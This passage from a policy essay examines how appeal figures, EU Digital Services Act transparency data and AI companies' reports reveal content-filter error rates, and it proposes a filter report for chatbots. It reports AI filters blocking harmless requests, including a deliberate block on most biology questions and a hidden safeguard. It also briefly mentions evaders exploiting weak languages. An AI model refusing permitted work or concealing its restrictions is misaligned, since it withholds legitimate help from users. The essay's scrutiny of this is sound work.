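|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of honest users, 20% of evaders | 100 | 190 | 34% |
| 5% of honest users, 2% of evaders | 500 | 19 | 96% |

Both rows describe the same filter, and 91% of its flags are wrong. Someone who saw only the 34% figure might think the filter was right about two times in three.

The number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of mistakes a filter made. In the first row, 100 appeals succeeded, but the filter made about 10,000 mistakes. Answers that were silently weakened would hardly appear in these figures, since few users would know to appeal.

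Appeals also test decisions against the company's own rules. The European Commission reports that 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, rather than removing content reported as illegal. In June 2026, Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology questions on Fable 5. A virologist who appealed under that policy could well have lost, because the filter had done what the company intended. Developers need another way to find out when a rule is too broad.

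### Appeals to outside bodies

Very few users take a dispute outside the platform. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reports that outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Commission doesn't separate rulings on the merits from cases the platform lost by default.

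That distinction turns out to matter a great deal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions that this Dublin body made between April 2025 and March 2026:

- In 1,714 cases it examined the content and overturned the platform's decision.
- In 1,193 cases it examined the content and upheld the decision.
- In 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default.

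The platforms lost 59% of the cases the Centre could examine. Including defaults would raise the figure to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform failed to hand over the evidence.

| What the user disputed | Cases examined | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed the user's post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up a post the user considered harmful | More than 2,100 | 63% |
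| The platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most of the cases behind the 59% came from people who wanted a platform to remove more content. A chatbot user whose harmless question is blocked is more like someone whose post was removed, so the 52% is the better comparison. Even that figure covers only people persistent enough to appeal to an outside body.

Default decisions, made with information missing, probably explain some of the more dramatic results elsewhere. In Maynard's figures, platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes that reached a decision. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in 66% of the cases where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it had to decide with information missing, and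 it decided nearly all of those for the user.

Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, told Jahangir (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, that defaults happen mainly because a platform can't find the content or refuses to share it, for instance because it disputes that the case qualifies. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, Hughes said that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

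Users who win may still get nothing, because these rulings don't bind the platform. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. All five of the article's authors have an interest in the system's success, since two work for User Rights and three for Tremau, which sells moderation software, but the Meta figure doesn't make the system look effective.

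Appeals would also have to be much faster to help most chatbot users. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, by which time the biology student would have handed in her coursework. A complaint about one blocked question mainly helps the developer correct the filter before it blocks other students. But an account ban can last long enough to make a slow appeal worthwhile.

An outside reviewer of a chatbot's filter would need to see the conversation as well. Developers often store conversations, so finding one should be easier than finding a deleted post from a suspended account, but the conversation may be very private. The user could choose to send it with the appeal.

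Hughes told Jahangir that the number of disputes a platform generates probably depends most on how clearly it tells users they can bring one. A chatbot developer could keep its complaint count low by making the complaint button hard to find, so it should publish how many notices it sent alongside how many complaints it received.

### What outsiders learned from the Transparency Database

Under the DSA, online platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal details, to a public database run by the Commission. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight social media services submitted between September 2023 and January 2024. The services enforced the vast majority of these moderation decisions automatically, and applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area.

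Automation was associated with faster decisions. When TikTok detected content in France manually, it was also more likely to decide the case manually, and its median delay there exceeded 30 days. This doesn't show whether the faster decisions were good. Outsiders could count decisions but couldn't check them, because the statements named the rule in standard wording and didn't link to the post, and none of the eight services recorded the language of the content.

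The database did expose one contradiction. X claimed in its statements to have moderated everything manually and on the same day, but described using automated tools in its transparency reports. Papaevangelou and Votta judged X's data unreliable, which outsiders could establish only because X had published two accounts of the same work.

Since July 2025 companies have had to use a common template for their reports. The European Commission matched the template's categories to those in the database so that people could check the reports against the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from the same eight services. The table covers actions that companies took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and its two columns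 should have matched.

| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records were inconsistent about automation too. Facebook and Instagram reported using it extensively but didn't mark a single statement as fully automated. Some entries were too vague to be much use. Pinterest, for example, gave the content type of every item as "other". X typically took 31 days to submit a statement, although the DSA requires companies to do so "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues gave X the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report, and suspect that separate teams produce the two.

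The new template also includes three measures of how well automated moderation works. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a recall of 0.15%. Taken literally, this means its tools missed nearly all rule-breaking items.

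This can happen because most content is harmless. The filter in the million-request example has an accuracy of 99.0%, a recall of 95% and a precision of only 9%. Only 1,000 of the requests are harmful, so a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. A developer that published only accuracy could therefore make a useless filter look excellent without reporting anything false.

Appeal figures can provide a rough check on these claims. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6%, which implies that about 2.4% of its automated flags were mistakes. But it reversed its decisions in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints. That is about 7.1 million reversals, or 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions in its report. The figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, but reversals alone appear to exceed the total number of mistakes that TikTok's precision implies, even though complaints amounted to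 only about 6% of its actions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both AI companies publish DSA reports, but these contain very little about output filters. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered in the EU: ChatGPT, its search function, users' custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator. It omits Codex and the API.

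OpenAI's definition of a moderation measure includes actions that affect people's ability to use its services. That might cover blocked replies, but the letter doesn't mention them. OpenAI was more specific in its report for 2024, which says it closed accounts, disabled shared links to conversations, blocked particular search results, restricted custom chatbots and removed forum posts. It did not list blocking, rerouting or weakening ChatGPT's own replies.

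Even the actions OpenAI counts can be hard to interpret. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI says it files warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so a person who received a warning and kept using ChatGPT falls into the same category as someone who lost access.

In the letter, OpenAI mentions human oversight and safeguards but gives no error rate. In the 2024 report, under a heading on accuracy and possible errors, it reported a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test. It didn't give the starting score, so a reader can't tell how many mistakes remained. OpenAI did explain that human staff review appeals from people whose accounts it has closed. In the newer letter, it writes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" but doesn't specify which.

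The main figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page concern government requests for data and reports of child abuse material. They don't include filter blocks or appeals.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the DSA. The overview doesn't list those parts or give any error rates or appeal figures. It describes classifiers that check conversations in real time, and says that some of Claude's protections apply to parts of the service that the DSA doesn't cover. The DSA probably doesn't treat Claude's replies as user content, and if so, the company has no obvious reason to count blocked replies. Anthropic also notes, reasonably, that the EU's template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

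Anthropic discloses more about account bans. It reports on its Transparency Hub that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals, but only 0.4% of all bans. If the people who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. If nearly everyone with a good case appealed, the number would be closer to 42,000. The published figures don't show which estimate is more accurate, and they don't include people whose questions a filter stopped.

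### What a useful filter report would contain

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects such output and report how often users encountered it. The company would also assess how well its enforcement and safety filters work.

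The proposal focuses on harmful material that gets through. A company could answer every question in it without counting the harmless requests its filters blocked, so a report on filters needs to include that number too.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies don't have to examine every conversation, because a small sample is enough to estimate a rate. In the million-request example, a developer could pick 1,000 of the 10,940 flagged requests at random and have people judge them. If 910 were harmless, the developer could report that 91% of flags were wrong, give or take about two percentage points. That would mean the filter had flagged roughly 9,960 harmless requests, or 1% of all harmless traffic.

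The reviewers could also record when a filter was right to act but chose the wrong action. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide for moderation workers, distinguishes this mistake from acting when no action was due. For example, a chatbot filter might block a question that the developer's policy would have sent to a weaker model.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate how many harmful requests the filter misses. In the example, only 50 of the 989,060 requests that got through were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 95% of the time. Developers have to estimate misses by attacking the filter themselves or paying others to do it.

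Scoring companies on what they disclose is another way to encourage better reports. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on individual indicators. For the index's December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires training data, based on a passage that names broad sources such as public web pages and data from users who opted in. An indicator for output filters could similarly reward general information without requiring thresholds. But a disclosure score doesn't establish that the disclosed numbers are right, and the mismatches that Trujillo and colleagues found are a reason to check them.

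The table lists what a filter report could contain. The figures come from the million-request example, with some invented details added.

| Figure | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked and flagged, by subject | 1,000,000 checked, 10,940 flagged | Public |
| What the filter did with them | 2,000 blocked, 8,940 sent to a weaker model, none silently weakened | Public |
| Share of these actions that users were told about | 100% | Public |
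| Harmless share of flags, with the definition of "harmless" | 91%, from a sample of 1,000 | Public |
| Share of harmless requests flagged, by subject and language | 1% overall | Public |
| Complaints, reversals and typical waiting time | 290 complaints, 100 reversed, two days | Public |
| Major changes to the filter, with dates | Biology filter loosened on 6 August | Public |
| Share of harmful requests missed, by subject and language | 5% overall | Auditors |
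| Thresholds, trigger phrases and account signals | "Block any request that scores above 0.8" | Auditors |

A developer could publish the first seven rows without revealing how the filter detects anything. Publishing the third row would have been awkward for Anthropic in June 2026, because its safeguard on frontier AI development was hidden.

Publishing a filter's error rates by language needs some care. Speakers of Slovak or Maltese would benefit from knowing that a filter often blocks their harmless questions, but publishing the languages in which it misses the most harmful requests would show evaders which language to use. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators by language, and the EU's template includes recall, the share of violating content that a filter catches. Publishing recall by language may be tolerable for spam or nudity, but for a filter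 on biological weapons those figures should go only to auditors.

Auditors should also choose which flagged requests to sample and compare the published totals with the filter's logs. Otherwise a developer could sample an easy week and publish a much lower error rate without changing the filter.
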